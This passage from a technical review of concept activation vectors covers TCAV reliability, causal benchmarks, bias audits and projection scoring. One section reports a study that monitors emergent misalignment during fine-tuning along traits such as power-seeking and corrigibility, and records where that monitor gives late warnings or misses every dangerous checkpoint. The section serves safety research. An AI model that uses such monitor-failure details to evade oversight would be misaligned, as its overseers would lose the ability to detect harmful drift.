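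|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.80 |

Forty runs give a much steadier score than five, but no more evidence that the concept has a positive influence. The expected score moves towards 0.5 about as fast as the standard deviation falls, so a t-test gains no power. Low variance is a poor goal by itself, since a procedure that always returned 0.5 would have zero variance.

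The sensitivity measured with a single CAV on all 400 examples is 1 standard deviation from zero, compared with 0.80 for the averaged signs. Because this distance grows with the square root of the number of examples, a single CAV would reach 0.80 with about 64% of them (0.80² = 0.64). Reducing each run to a sign therefore has about the same effect as discarding 36% of the examples.

### A test on photographs of birds

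Schnoor and colleagues tested their method on CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs with labelled attributes. They kept the main part of a ResNet-18 image classifier fixed and trained a nonlinear head on top, so sensitivities could differ between photographs. The test covered ten attributes, ten species, three training runs of the head, and sample sizes of 40, 160 and 400. For each setting they drew new examples 250 times and computed every score from the same draws, with five runs for multi-run TCAV.

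The version of α-TCAV matched to five runs had the lowest variance of all the methods, and its scores stayed close to the multi-run scores. Ordinary TCAV had the highest variance. The smooth scores ranked the concepts in almost the same order as the scores they were meant to replace, so an analyst who only wants to know which concepts matter most has little reason to switch.

As the number of samples $N$ grew, the variance of the CAV fell at about the expected $1/N$ rate. The variance of the class scores fell more slowly, but it fell for every method, including ordinary TCAV. This supports the view that the levelling off Wenkmann and Garreau observed is often a slow decline.

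To check the probabilities, Schnoor and colleagues used the sign of each sensitivity along a CAV fitted to a large reference set as a substitute for its true sign. The calibrated score predicted these signs best when the reference CAV came from all positive and negative examples pooled. This result is encouraging, but it partly tests whether a CAV from a small sample predicts a CAV from a large one. When they compared birds with and without the attribute within each species, and weighted the species equally, the more cautious matched version was generally the better predictor.

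### Which method for which purpose

Both papers recommend training a single CAV on the full budget when the goal is the direction itself, as in steering or projection scoring. They disagree only about the TCAV score, and which advice is better depends largely on the supply of examples. If random pictures are practically unlimited, the analyst can add runs without making each one smaller. Forty runs with 80 examples each keep the expected score at 0.67 and reduce its standard deviation to 0.07, so the score is more than two standard deviations above 0.5. Averaging over runs then works well and needs no model of the noise. If the total number of examples is fixed, Schnoor and colleagues have the better argument, because every extra run makes the others less informative.

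Multi-run TCAV is still the right choice for comparison with published results, most of which use it, and for the t-test, which needs separate runs. A comparison should use the same number of examples per run as the earlier work, because two concepts, one tested with 50 examples per run and the other with 500, can have different scores even if the network is equally sensitive to both.

Calibrated α-TCAV suits an analyst who wants to know how certain the sign of an influence is. However, a class score of 0.76 could mean either that every zebra has a 76% chance of a positive sensitivity, or that 76% of zebras certainly have one and the rest certainly don't. A histogram of $S_i/\tau_i$ distinguishes these cases. Like ordinary TCAV, the score doesn't measure the size of the influence.

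The mean sensitivity measures size, and a single CAV is enough to estimate its standard error. The analyst averages the gradients over the class and computes $S$ and $\tau$ for this average as for a single input. The analyst can also use the standard error from a pilot sample to plan the full sample, because halving the error takes four times as many examples of both kinds.

More samples do not correct a misaligned direction. In the bird experiment, a CAV may partly represent the species that share an attribute. The error of some smooth scores, measured against the species-balanced reference, rose modestly there as the budget grew from 40 to 400. Noise had kept these scores close to 0.5 when there were few examples, and adding more moved them towards the value for the misaligned direction.

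## How TCAV's answers compare with known answers

A TCAV score can be stable and statistically significant and still be wrong about the network. To measure how often that happens, we need networks whose use of concepts is known by other means. The cleanest case is Pahde and colleagues' cartoon birds, whose classes each differ by one part. The other tests are messier, and TCAV does worse in several of them.

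### Captions written into photographs

Kim and colleagues made a dataset of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. They trained four networks on versions whose captions ranged from always naming the object to always being a random word. A network trained on reliable captions can learn to use the word, the object, or both, so the researchers tested each network on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network could recognise the object itself.

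For each class, they fitted an image CAV from its pictures and a caption CAV from pictures in which they had shuffled all the pixels outside the caption. For cabs, the image mattered more than the caption in all four networks, according to both the accuracy test and the TCAV scores. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions and the TCAV score of the image concept both rose as the captions became less reliable.

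This is encouraging but weak evidence. A method that always favoured the image would also have been right about cabs, so the evidence for agreement is largely one trend across four networks, and Kim and colleagues give no number for how close the agreement is. Their ground truth is also approximate. If a network could get the right answer from either the caption or the object, it would stay accurate without captions, and the caption would appear unimportant in the test even though the network uses it. Pictures with contradictory captions, such as a cab labelled "cucumber", would have shown which one determines the network's answer.

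A study of saliency maps used the same networks. Fifty people recruited online looked at pictures with their saliency maps and rated how important the object and the caption were to the network. They correctly identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The study used two kinds of saliency map, and whenever one kind led people to the right answer, the other did not.

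That is a bad result for saliency maps, but it doesn't directly compare them with TCAV. No similar group of fifty people was asked to interpret TCAV scores, and the researchers who read the scores knew how they had built the networks.

### Findings in working networks

Kim and colleagues also ran TCAV on GoogLeNet and Inception-v3, two image classifiers then widely used. Many results matched common sense, such as the relevance of red to fire engines, stripes to zebras and Siberian huskies to dogsleds. Others suggested bias, although neither network had gender or race among its classes. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and one race was relevant to "ping-pong ball", which agreed with an earlier finding by other researchers. The race concept influenced the results more strongly near the output, while textures such as stripes already influenced them in earlier layers.

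None of these findings can be checked against a known answer. The apron result is plausible, but if most people wearing aprons in the training photographs were women, an analyst would expect this result whether or not the network uses gender. The "female" CAV could also partly represent aprons or kitchens, if the example pictures of women contained more of them than the comparison pictures did.

The medical case has slightly better support. The network graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The grades ran from level 0 (none) to level 4 (the most severe). Kim and colleagues tested the signs doctors look for. At level 4, the relevant signs scored high and an irrelevant one scored low. At level 1, a kind of aneurysm more typical of level 2 also scored fairly high. This is consistent with the network's errors, since it often graded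 level 1 cases as level 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give these aneurysms less weight for level 1.

The TCAV scores were computed without information about the over-grading, so the match is some evidence for TCAV's answer. But the aneurysms can cause over-grading only if they raise the level 2 logit more than the level 1 logit. Computing the sensitivity of the difference between these logits on level 1 photographs would test this directly.

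### Changing the concept in the picture

The most direct way to learn whether a network uses a concept is to change the concept in the input and leave everything else alone. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the causal effect of a concept $C$ on a network's output $f$ as

$$\text{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}\,[f \mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}\,[f \mid do(C=0)].$$

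The "do" means that someone adds the concept to the picture or removes it, rather than sorting existing pictures by whether they contain it. Been Kim, who led the work on TCAV, co-wrote the paper.

The tests used pictures that could be edited exactly. In one dataset, the network classifies a red or green bar as horizontal or vertical. In another, it classifies pictures as bathrooms or showers, and some of the pictures have an object pasted in. Making a concept, such as a colour or an object, more common in one class than in the other could lead the network to use it for classification.

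| Concept | Share with the concept in each class | True effect | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Red bar | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Red bar | 98% and 2% | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| Red bar | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Pasted object | 95% and 5% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 1.00 |

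The two columns of results have different scales. A concept with no influence has a true effect of 0 but normally a TCAV score of 0.5, and a high score can be correct even when the effect is small. The first row is still a mistake unless it is noise, which it could partly be, since Schnoor and colleagues show that the sign votes stay unstable when the true sensitivity is near zero. A clearer failure involves a network trained on data in which 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical bars were red. The network gave the same answer whatever the bar's colour, yet TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0.

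Within each dataset, the scores rank the networks in the correct order. This is weak evidence that they measure the true effect, because the true effect in the table mostly grows with the correlation between concept and class. A method that measured only the correlation would give a similar order. The true effect doesn't follow the correlation in the 90% network, and there the ranking is wrong: the network scores 1.0, higher than the 0.96 of a network with a larger true effect (0.39).

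Goyal and colleagues call TCAV a correlation-based method. That is only half right, since the gradient describes what the network computes and owes nothing to correlations in the analyst's pictures. The correlation can enter through the CAV. Suppose that being red adds a vector $u$ to the activation and being horizontal adds a vector $w$, and that the analyst takes the example pictures from the 60/40 dataset. Then 60% of the red examples are horizontal, against 40% of the green ones, and the pattern-CAV before scaling is

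$$\bar h_{\text{red}} - \bar h_{\text{green}} = (u + 0.6\,w) - 0.4\,w = u + 0.2\,w.$$

A network that ignores colour has $\nabla z \cdot u = 0$, so the measured sensitivity is $0.2\,\nabla z \cdot w$. This is positive for every picture in which being more horizontal raises the "horizontal" logit. If that is true of all the pictures tested, the score for "red" is 1. With the 90/10 dataset the factor rises to 0.8, but the score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, not its size, so even the weak correlation can produce the maximum score.

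Held-out accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because the bar's orientation alone is enough to tell red from green with 90% accuracy in the 90/10 dataset.

To fix this, the analyst can choose examples in which the concept and the class are independent, here with equal numbers of horizontal and vertical bars in each colour, so that the term in $w$ cancels. Kim and colleagues did something similar in the caption experiment when they shuffled the pixels, which removed the cucumber from the examples of the word "cucumber". This may be why TCAV did so much better there. The fix is difficult in practice because the analyst has to know what to balance.

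When pictures can't be edited exactly, Goyal and colleagues train a generative model to produce pairs of pictures that differ only in the concept. For the bars with a true effect of 0.58, this method estimated 0.59. However, the generative model can pick up the same correlations as a CAV, and training it requires many pictures labelled for the concept.

### Restaurant reviews

The main early test on text is *CEBaB*, a benchmark by Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022). The networks to be explained are small language models from before 2020, such as BERT and GPT-2, and an older type of text network. The researchers started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid people to rewrite them, changing one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) and keeping the rest the same. Each aspect could be positive, negative or unmentioned. For example, a review that praised the lobster and complained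 about the waiter might become one that complained about both. With the rewrites, the dataset has 15,089 texts. Five people checked each text, and by majority vote, 99% of the edits had the intended result.

The researchers then trained networks to predict each review's star rating. They defined the effect of an edit on a network as the change in its output probabilities from one version of the review to the other. Changing the food from bad to good raised BERT's predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, and changing the noise from bad to good raised it by 0.75. An explanation method must predict the change in probabilities for each review without seeing the rewritten version. Its error is the distance between the predicted and actual changes, measured in three ways: by direction alone (0 is perfect, 1 is a right angle and 2 is the opposite direction), by size alone, and by both together.

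| Method, for BERT with five star ratings | Error in direction | Error in size | Error in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Similar review | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Regression on the aspect labels | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Removing the concept from the activation | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The simple baseline, "similar review", finds another review that has the aspects the edited one would have, and takes the difference between the network's outputs for that review and the original. TCAV did no better than a random guess on direction and worse on size. When the networks only had to tell good reviews from bad ones, TCAV's error in size for BERT was 0.30, compared with 0.52 for the random guess and 0.19 for the baseline. TCAV still did no better than random on direction.

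Differences between this test's method and ordinary TCAV account for much of the failure. Abraham and colleagues used the concept sensitivity itself as the prediction for each review, after passing it through a function that keeps it between −1 and 1. They fitted the "food" CAV to separate reviews that mention the food from reviews that don't. Reviews that praise the food and reviews that criticise it are both positive examples, so the direction represents talking about food, and there's little reason for that to raise or lower the rating.

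TCAV also had no information about whether an edit made the food better or worse. Suppose a method predicts the same change $e$ for an edit and for its reverse, while the actual changes are $t$ and $-t$. If $c$ is the cosine similarity of $e$ and $t$, the two errors in direction are $1-c$ and $1+c$, which average 1 whatever the method predicts. TCAV's predictions can differ somewhat between the two versions of a review, because the gradient differs, but this averaging probably explains why its error was so close to 1.00.

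TCAV may look better on the easier task, with two ratings instead of five, only because most edits changed the output less. For BERT, its error in size was almost the same as its error in size and direction together, at 0.78 and 0.82 with five ratings and 0.30 and 0.31 with two. A method that always predicted almost no change would show the same pattern, since both errors would then nearly equal the size of the actual change.

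A fairer test would fit a relative CAV between good and bad food and reverse its sign when the edit goes from good to bad. CEBaB didn't do this, so it shows that a naive use of CAVs can't predict the effect of an edit, but gives little evidence about whether "good food" would get a sensible TCAV score.

In *LIBERTy*, a later benchmark, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) obtain the true effects without human rewrites, which they say only approximate the review that would have existed if the food had been different. They define equations for how concepts influence each other. In a set of invented CVs, for example, gender affects education and work experience. A language model turns the resulting values into text. To change a concept, they rerun the equations with the new value and generate the text again from the same template and the same invented person.

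They used TCAV's concept vectors inside ConceptSHAP, a method that divides a network's predictive performance among the concepts, and did not test TCAV on its own. For a network that predicts whether a nurse will experience violence at work, the three most important concepts were gender, department and age. ConceptSHAP's top three were gender, race and seniority, so it got one right. It also got one of the top three right in a disease-detection task. The nurse dataset has seven concepts, so three picked at random would include about 1.3 of the right ones on average.

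Comparing similar texts again did best, this time with a network trained on the task to judge similarity. The ranking of other methods changed, however. Counterfactual texts written by a language model had beaten matching on CEBaB but lost to it on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models edit text much as people do, which helps only when people wrote the known answers. Some caution about the exact ranking on either benchmark is therefore sensible. Methods based on CAVs did poorly on both, although neither benchmark tested TCAV in its original form.

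### Auditing a speaking test

Bias audits are a natural use for TCAV, because an attribute such as a speaker's first language should have no influence. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (Labroo, Qian and Knill, 2026) examines two networks that grade spoken English. One uses BERT and takes only a transcript as input. The other uses Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, and takes the audio as well. The main data came from 1,657 learners with scores from 0 to 6.

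A concept counts as a potential source of bias in this study only if it passes two tests. A linear classifier must be able to recover it from the activations, and its CAV must be aligned with the gradient of the predicted score. Alignment is one minus the cosine similarity of the two, averaged over speakers. A value of 1 means no influence, a lower value means that the concept raises the score, and a higher value means that it lowers the score. Proficiency itself serves as a check with a known answer, since it ought to raise the score. (In earlier work, Wei, Gales and Knill had deliberately put a first-language bias into a simpler grader, and their CAV analysis recovered it.)

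| Concept | BERT, 600 numbers | BERT, 20 numbers | Whisper, 2,048 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least elementary English (A2) | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| First language Dutch | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| First language Gujarati | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Female | 0.99 | 1.11 | 1.02 |
| Typical distance from 1 for a random direction | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

Gender in the Whisper grader is the clearest example of why two tests are needed. The classifier recovered gender with 85% accuracy, which would have raised an alarm in an audit that only trained probes. But the alignment was 1.02, so the grader appears to encode gender without using it much.

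Dutch looks like the opposite case, with an alignment of 0.52 in the later BERT layer. But human examiners also scored Dutch speakers 0.82 points higher on average, which may explain the alignment. Labroo and colleagues rightly take this gap into account and don't call the alignment unfair. If Dutch speakers are better at English, the "Dutch" CAV partly represents proficiency, and even a fair grader would respond to it. Fitting the CAV on Dutch and other speakers with the same human scores would remove most of the proficiency component.

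I would be more careful than the paper about comparing layers, [...]

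## Scoring inputs by projection onto a concept direction

Unlike a TCAV score, a projection score doesn't require the gradient of an output, so an analyst can compute it for any input, even before the network has produced an answer. Projection scores are therefore useful for finding texts about a topic, monitoring a model for signs of a trait, and ranking training data.

### Four versions of the score

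Let $v$ be a CAV of length one, $h$ the activation of the input, $m$ the mean activation of some reference inputs, and $\bar n$ a typical activation length, such as the median of $\lVert h\rVert$. The common versions are

$$\text{raw} = h\cdot v,\qquad \text{cosine} = \frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert h\rVert},\qquad \text{centred} = (h-m)\cdot v,\qquad \text{rescaled} = \frac{h\cdot v}{\bar n}.$$

An analyst can also combine them, for example by centring first and then taking the cosine. Suppose $v = (1, 0)$, $m = (3, 12)$ and $\bar n = 10$.

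| Input | Activation | Raw | Cosine | Centred | Rescaled | Centred cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 8) | 6 | 0.60 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| B | (4, 3) | 4 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.11 |
| C | (5, 12) | 5 | 0.38 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.00 |

Which input ranks first depends on the version of the score. A has the largest raw score. B has the largest cosine because its activation has a small norm. C has the largest centred cosine because its difference from the mean, though small, lies entirely along the concept direction.

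Centring subtracts the same number, $m\cdot v$, from every score, and rescaling divides every score by the same number, so neither changes the order of the inputs. Both matter for comparisons between concepts, layers or models. For example, input A scores 6 along (1, 0) and 8 along (0, 1), so the second concept looks stronger. After centring, the scores are 3 and −4, because the average input scores 3 along the first direction and 12 along the second.

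A raw projection is the activation's length times the cosine of its angle to the concept direction, so a set of inputs with longer activations can score higher at the same angle. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) uses the cosine alone to remove this effect. In a concept bottleneck model for bird photographs, *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) attributes 99.7% of the variance in raw concept scores to lengths and 0.3% to the cosine. Some of the 99.7% comes from differences in the lengths of the concept vectors, which CAVs scaled to length one don't have.

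The length of an activation vector seems to carry little information about concepts in language models. According to *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), linear probes were almost as accurate on activations scaled to length one as on the originals, while probes given only the length were close to chance. Length also varies with a token's position in the prompt, so the cosine is a good choice for comparing tokens.

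Cosine similarity is sensitive to the mean. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) used it to match neurons with concepts, then added 1 to every activation. Match quality fell from roughly 0.9 to under 0.05, even though the next layer could easily cancel the added constant. The centred cosine, which subtracts the mean first, avoids this problem. A few very large coordinates can also dominate a cosine. For this reason, raw cosines between probe directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 within one model in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, so the paper divides each coordinate by its standard deviation before comparing directions.

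The raw score is a reasonable default for ranking inputs within one model and layer if their activations have similar lengths, and the centred cosine is better if they don't. A high centred cosine is less trustworthy for an input whose activation is very close to the mean, such as C, because a little noise could produce it.

### Leaving out the example being scored

An example that helped to build a CAV scores too high along it. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, explains why for a difference of means. Let the concept set contain $n$ texts with activations $h_1, \dots, h_n$. Before scaling, the score of text $i$ is

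$$h_i\cdot\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_j h_j - m\Bigr) = \frac{\lVert h_i\rVert^2}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\neq i} h_i\cdot h_j - h_i\cdot m.$$

The first term is the dot product of the text's activation with itself, so it's positive whatever the text is about. It's also large compared with the dot product of any two different texts' activations, because the parts those activations don't share are nearly at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions.

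Suppose an analyst makes a "CAV" (with $m = 0$) by averaging 50 activations, each made of 4,096 numbers that are pure noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Each activation's dot product with the average includes its own squared length divided by 50, which is about 4,096/50 ≈ 82. The average has a length of about 9, so after dividing by that length, each of the 50 examples scores about 9, while new examples score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1. The scores would separate the 50 examples perfectly from new ones, even though there is no concept to detect. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it.

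The remedy is to score each text along a vector built from the others. With a difference of means this takes almost no computation, since the mean without text $i$ is

$$\bar h_{-i} = \frac{n\bar h - h_i}{n-1}.$$

Gangloff leaves the reference mean $m$ unchanged because it averages over the texts for all concepts, so a single text hardly affects it. A filter-CAV requires a new fit, so it's easier to divide the examples into several parts and score each part with a classifier trained on the rest. Choosing a layer or a threshold can also inflate results. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) therefore requires researchers to make every such choice on one part of the data and compute scores on another.

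### What the scores capture about mathematical concepts

Gangloff used projection scores to study how much of a concept's meaning a difference of means captures. Mathematics suits this test because its concepts have exact definitions. The study covered 201 of them, including "ring", "metric space" and "the pigeonhole principle". A language model wrote up to 90 short texts about each, and Gangloff recorded the activation at each text's last token. Each concept's CAV was its mean activation minus the average over all concepts.

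The scores separated topics moderately well. From about a quarter of the way through the networks onward, a text about the concept outscored a text about something else 72–79% of the time. For a representation built from counts of words and word pairs, the figure was 98%, probably in part because 38% of the texts named their concept, although the model had been instructed not to name it.

The scores also reflected how closely two concepts are related. Gangloff drew a graph with an arrow from one structure to another if every instance of the first is an instance of the second. On a scale where a concept's own texts score 1 and the average text scores 0, texts about its special cases scored 0.42 at three steps away and 0.26 at five in one model. Word counts produced the same decline, and the decline disappeared from the model's scores after Gangloff removed the part that word counts could predict.

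The scores did not capture which of two concepts includes the other. Every field is a ring, but a text about rings is usually not about fields, so a text about fields should score higher on "ring" than a text about rings does on "field". Across 520 pairs of this kind, the scores had the right order only 54–59% of the time, and none of these results differed clearly from 50%.

The projection scores did no better at showing whether an object is an example of a structure. Texts about the permutations of three objects scored higher on "abelian group" (a group in which combining two elements in either order gives the same result) than texts about the integers, even though the integers form an abelian group and the permutations don't.

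The models did represent this information. A probe trained on statements such as "x is an abelian group" distinguished true ones from near misses with an AUC of about 0.85 in a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.98 in one with 32 billion. (The AUC is the probability that a random positive example outscores a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) Even a difference of means captured some of it. Gangloff took activations at the object's name in questions such as "Is x an abelian group?" and subtracted the mean for objects that aren't abelian groups from the mean for those that are. On texts about the objects, such directions reached an AUC of 0.73–0.89, compared with 0.48–0.61 for the ordinary CAVs, although they still got at most two of the six hardest comparisons right. A low score along one CAV is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information, because the analyst may have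 chosen the wrong examples or read the activation at the wrong token.

### From many token scores to one

A language model computes an activation for every token, and many image models compute one for every patch of the picture. An analyst who wants one score per input has to combine them, which researchers call pooling. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists the usual options:

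- the mean of the token scores
- the maximum
- the score of the last token
- the largest average over any window of, say, ten consecutive tokens
- a weighted average that gives high-scoring tokens more weight

Suppose two texts each have 100 tokens. In the first, two neighbouring tokens score 8 and the rest score 0. In the second, every token scores 0.5. The second text has the higher mean score, 0.5 against 0.16. The first has the higher maximum, 8 against 0.5, and the higher mean over its best ten-token window, 1.6 against 0.5.

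The mean suits questions about how much of a text concerns the concept. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, assembled paragraphs with different numbers of sentences about environmental, social or governance matters. The mean score from a linear probe tracked that number better than a score from concept vectors did. For raw scores, but not for cosines, the mean over tokens equals the projection of the mean activation, so an analyst can average first and project once.

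The maximum token score is suited to detecting whether the concept appears anywhere in a text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses it because averaging dilutes a short harmful passage in a long context. However, a longer text gives noise more chances to produce a high score. If the scores of irrelevant tokens were independent and normally distributed, the largest of 100 would average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 10,000 would average 3.9. A threshold chosen on short texts could therefore cause many false alarms on long ones.

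The last token is the natural choice for properties of a whole text, because in a model that reads from left to right, only its activation can depend on the whole text. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) found that the last token separated the two groups better than the maximum did, both for the truthfulness of answers and for the sentiment of reviews, in all three models.

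### Why the highest scores are the most reliable

For concepts that occupy only part of an input, the maximum does much better. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) tested this with photographs in which people had outlined objects or materials, and with texts in which people had marked passages such as a counterclaim or an expression of joy. The researchers chose the layer and threshold for each method on separate validation data. The results below are for one model that handles both images and text. They are F1 scores, which combine the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found.

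| Dataset | Mean | Last token | Asking the model | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (images) | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| OpenSurfaces (images) | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Pascal (images) | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| PERSUADE (essays) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan (reviews) | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions (emotions) | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Most of a concept's tokens don't score unusually high. On OpenSurfaces, even at the best depth, only about 40% of them scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from pictures without the concept. But most pictures with the concept had at least one token above that level. Goldberg and colleagues call the tokens in this upper tail SuperActivators. For most concepts, detection worked best when only the top 5–10% of the concept's tokens passed the threshold, because a lower threshold let in too much noise from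 other tokens.

Their explanation involves attention, the operation by which a token's activation takes in information from other tokens. Suppose that one attention component both responds to the concept and writes it back. If token $i$ has score $s_i$, its new score is

$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda\sum_j \alpha_{ij}s_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\gamma s_i s_j}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma s_i s_k}},$$

where $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants. A token with a high score gives more weight to other high-scoring tokens, so it receives a larger addition.

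In an example with 20 tokens, one has a score of 2, one has 1 and the rest have 0, and both constants are 1. After one step, the scores are 3.46, 1.62 and 0.15. The gap between the top two grows from 1 to 1.84, and the gap between the second and the rest grows from 1 to 1.47. The top of the distribution spreads out faster if a few tokens already stand out from many low ones. Repeating the step many times concentrates attention on the most extreme tokens, and the relative differences between high scores shrink again.

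The theory doesn't explain why a few tokens stand out in the first place, and real layers do much more than it describes. But it has some causal support. Goldberg and colleagues removed attention components in order of how well they fit the theory. In 80 of 83 combinations of concept and model, this reduced the gap between the highest and the typical scores more than removing components in random order did.

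The result is compatible with Sadeghi and Becker's preference for the last token, because a dog occupies only a few patches of a photograph, while the truth of an answer depends on the whole answer. The analyst should choose the pooling method based on where the concept is likely to appear, and check it on labelled examples.

SuperActivators can also help locate a concept within an input. Goldberg and colleagues averaged the activations of each input's SuperActivators and used that average as the target in place of the general CAV. They then used nine attribution methods to estimate which parts of the input made it match the target. On COCO, the F1 score against human outlines rose from 0.49 to 0.55 with SHAP and from 0.49 to 0.50 with LIME. On PERSUADE, the F1 score with LIME rose from 0.32 to 0.40.

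A plain map of the raw token scores along the general CAV reached 0.65 on COCO, beating all nine methods with either target. On OpenSurfaces, the map reached only 0.31, while LIME with the SuperActivator target reached 0.68. The map takes little compute, so it's worth trying first, but these results don't justify relying on it.

### Tracking seven traits during fine-tuning

Projection scores can also measure how training changes a model. Fine-tuning a language model on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried to detect this effect from activations in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each.

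They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five instructions telling the model to show it and five telling it to do the opposite, and combined each instruction with 30 questions. This gave two sets of 150 activations, taken at the last input token. The trait's direction was the difference between the means of the two sets, scaled to length one.

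To choose the layer, they added the directions to the activations at several layers and had another model judge how much the answers changed. They kept only the steering strengths at which at least 90% of the answers remained coherent. In Qwen 2.5 7B, steering at layer 14 had a slightly stronger effect than at layer 16, but they chose layer 16 because it produced coherent answers more often.

Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and averaged the activations. With $\bar h^{(k)}$ for the average at checkpoint $k$ and $\bar h^{(0)}$ for the average before fine-tuning, the drift along trait $t$ is

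$$\frac{(\bar h^{(k)} - \bar h^{(0)})\cdot d_t}{\lVert\bar h^{(0)}\rVert},$$

where $d_t$ is the trait direction. This is a centred score, with the original model as the reference. The division is necessary because the length of the average activation differed about 80-fold between models. A drift of 5 would be half the length of an average activation of length 10 but less than 1% of one of length 800.

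For each model, the researchers trained a regression to predict the share of misaligned answers from the seven drifts. They called a checkpoint dangerous if that share exceeded 6%. On three fine-tuning datasets not used to train the regression, it missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 5 of 251 safe ones. A regression on the overall size of the activation change missed 52 dangerous checkpoints. A regression on seven random directions missed 43.9% of them, and one on seven unrelated traits, such as formality and humour, missed 36.9%.

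Large drift did not necessarily mean that a model gave misaligned answers. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned four models on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In two of the models, harmless training caused 72% and 65% as much drift as dangerous training, but it left the share of misaligned answers below 0.5% in all four. The pattern across the seven directions still distinguished most of the dangerous checkpoints from the harmless ones.

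The drifts predict misalignment but don't show which trait caused it, so the names of the directions shouldn't be taken too literally. A regression on honesty alone missed only 6 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints, and the traits that mattered most differed between models.

They also gave little advance warning. Of 24 dangerous runs, four set off the alarm before the model crossed the 6% line, 16 at the same checkpoint and four afterwards. The monitor's main advantage is that computing the drifts takes much less work than grading answers at every checkpoint. But its calibration doesn't always transfer. On Qwen 14B, the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint. Retraining the regression on that model's own data reduced the share it missed to 16.4%.

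### What follows from a high score

A high projection score means that the input's activation lies further along the concept direction than the activations of the reference inputs. If the CAV has passed the checks for concept alignment, a high score is evidence that the concept is present, but not that the model's output depends on the concept.

Sadeghi and Becker measured how far these two properties come apart. They compared directions of the form

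$$v_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\bar h_+ - \bar h_-),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix within the two sets of examples and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ gives a direction close to a good classifier's, and a very large one gives the pattern-CAV. For each direction, they measured how well it detected the concept and how much adding it to the activations changed the model's behaviour. To keep the comparison fair, they adjusted the strength so that every direction had the same side effect on unrelated text.

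In all three models and for both truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for detection was not the best for changing behaviour. The best detectors had an AUC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the pattern-CAV. For truthfulness, a near-best detector, the direction at $\lambda$ equal to the average variance, changed the model's preference for the true answer only 21–64% as much as the pattern-CAV did. For sentiment, the best detector changed behaviour about as much as the pattern-CAV. These results therefore support fitting separate vectors for detection and steering more strongly for truthfulness than for sentiment.

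In Gangloff's experiments, adding a CAV for a mathematical concept while the larger model answered questions such as "How many seconds are in a week?" raised the generated text's later projection score for most concepts. But another model's comparison of the texts with and without the addition showed no increase in how much they were about the concept.

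## Attributing a single prediction to concepts and to parts of the input

Explaining why a network classified a particular photograph as a zebra requires both projection and sensitivity, because a concept contributes to the prediction only if it is present in the photograph and the network uses it.

### Splitting a logit into contributions

Suppose that everything after the chosen layer is linear, so $z = w\cdot h + b$. Write the activation as a sum of concept directions of length one plus a remainder $r$:

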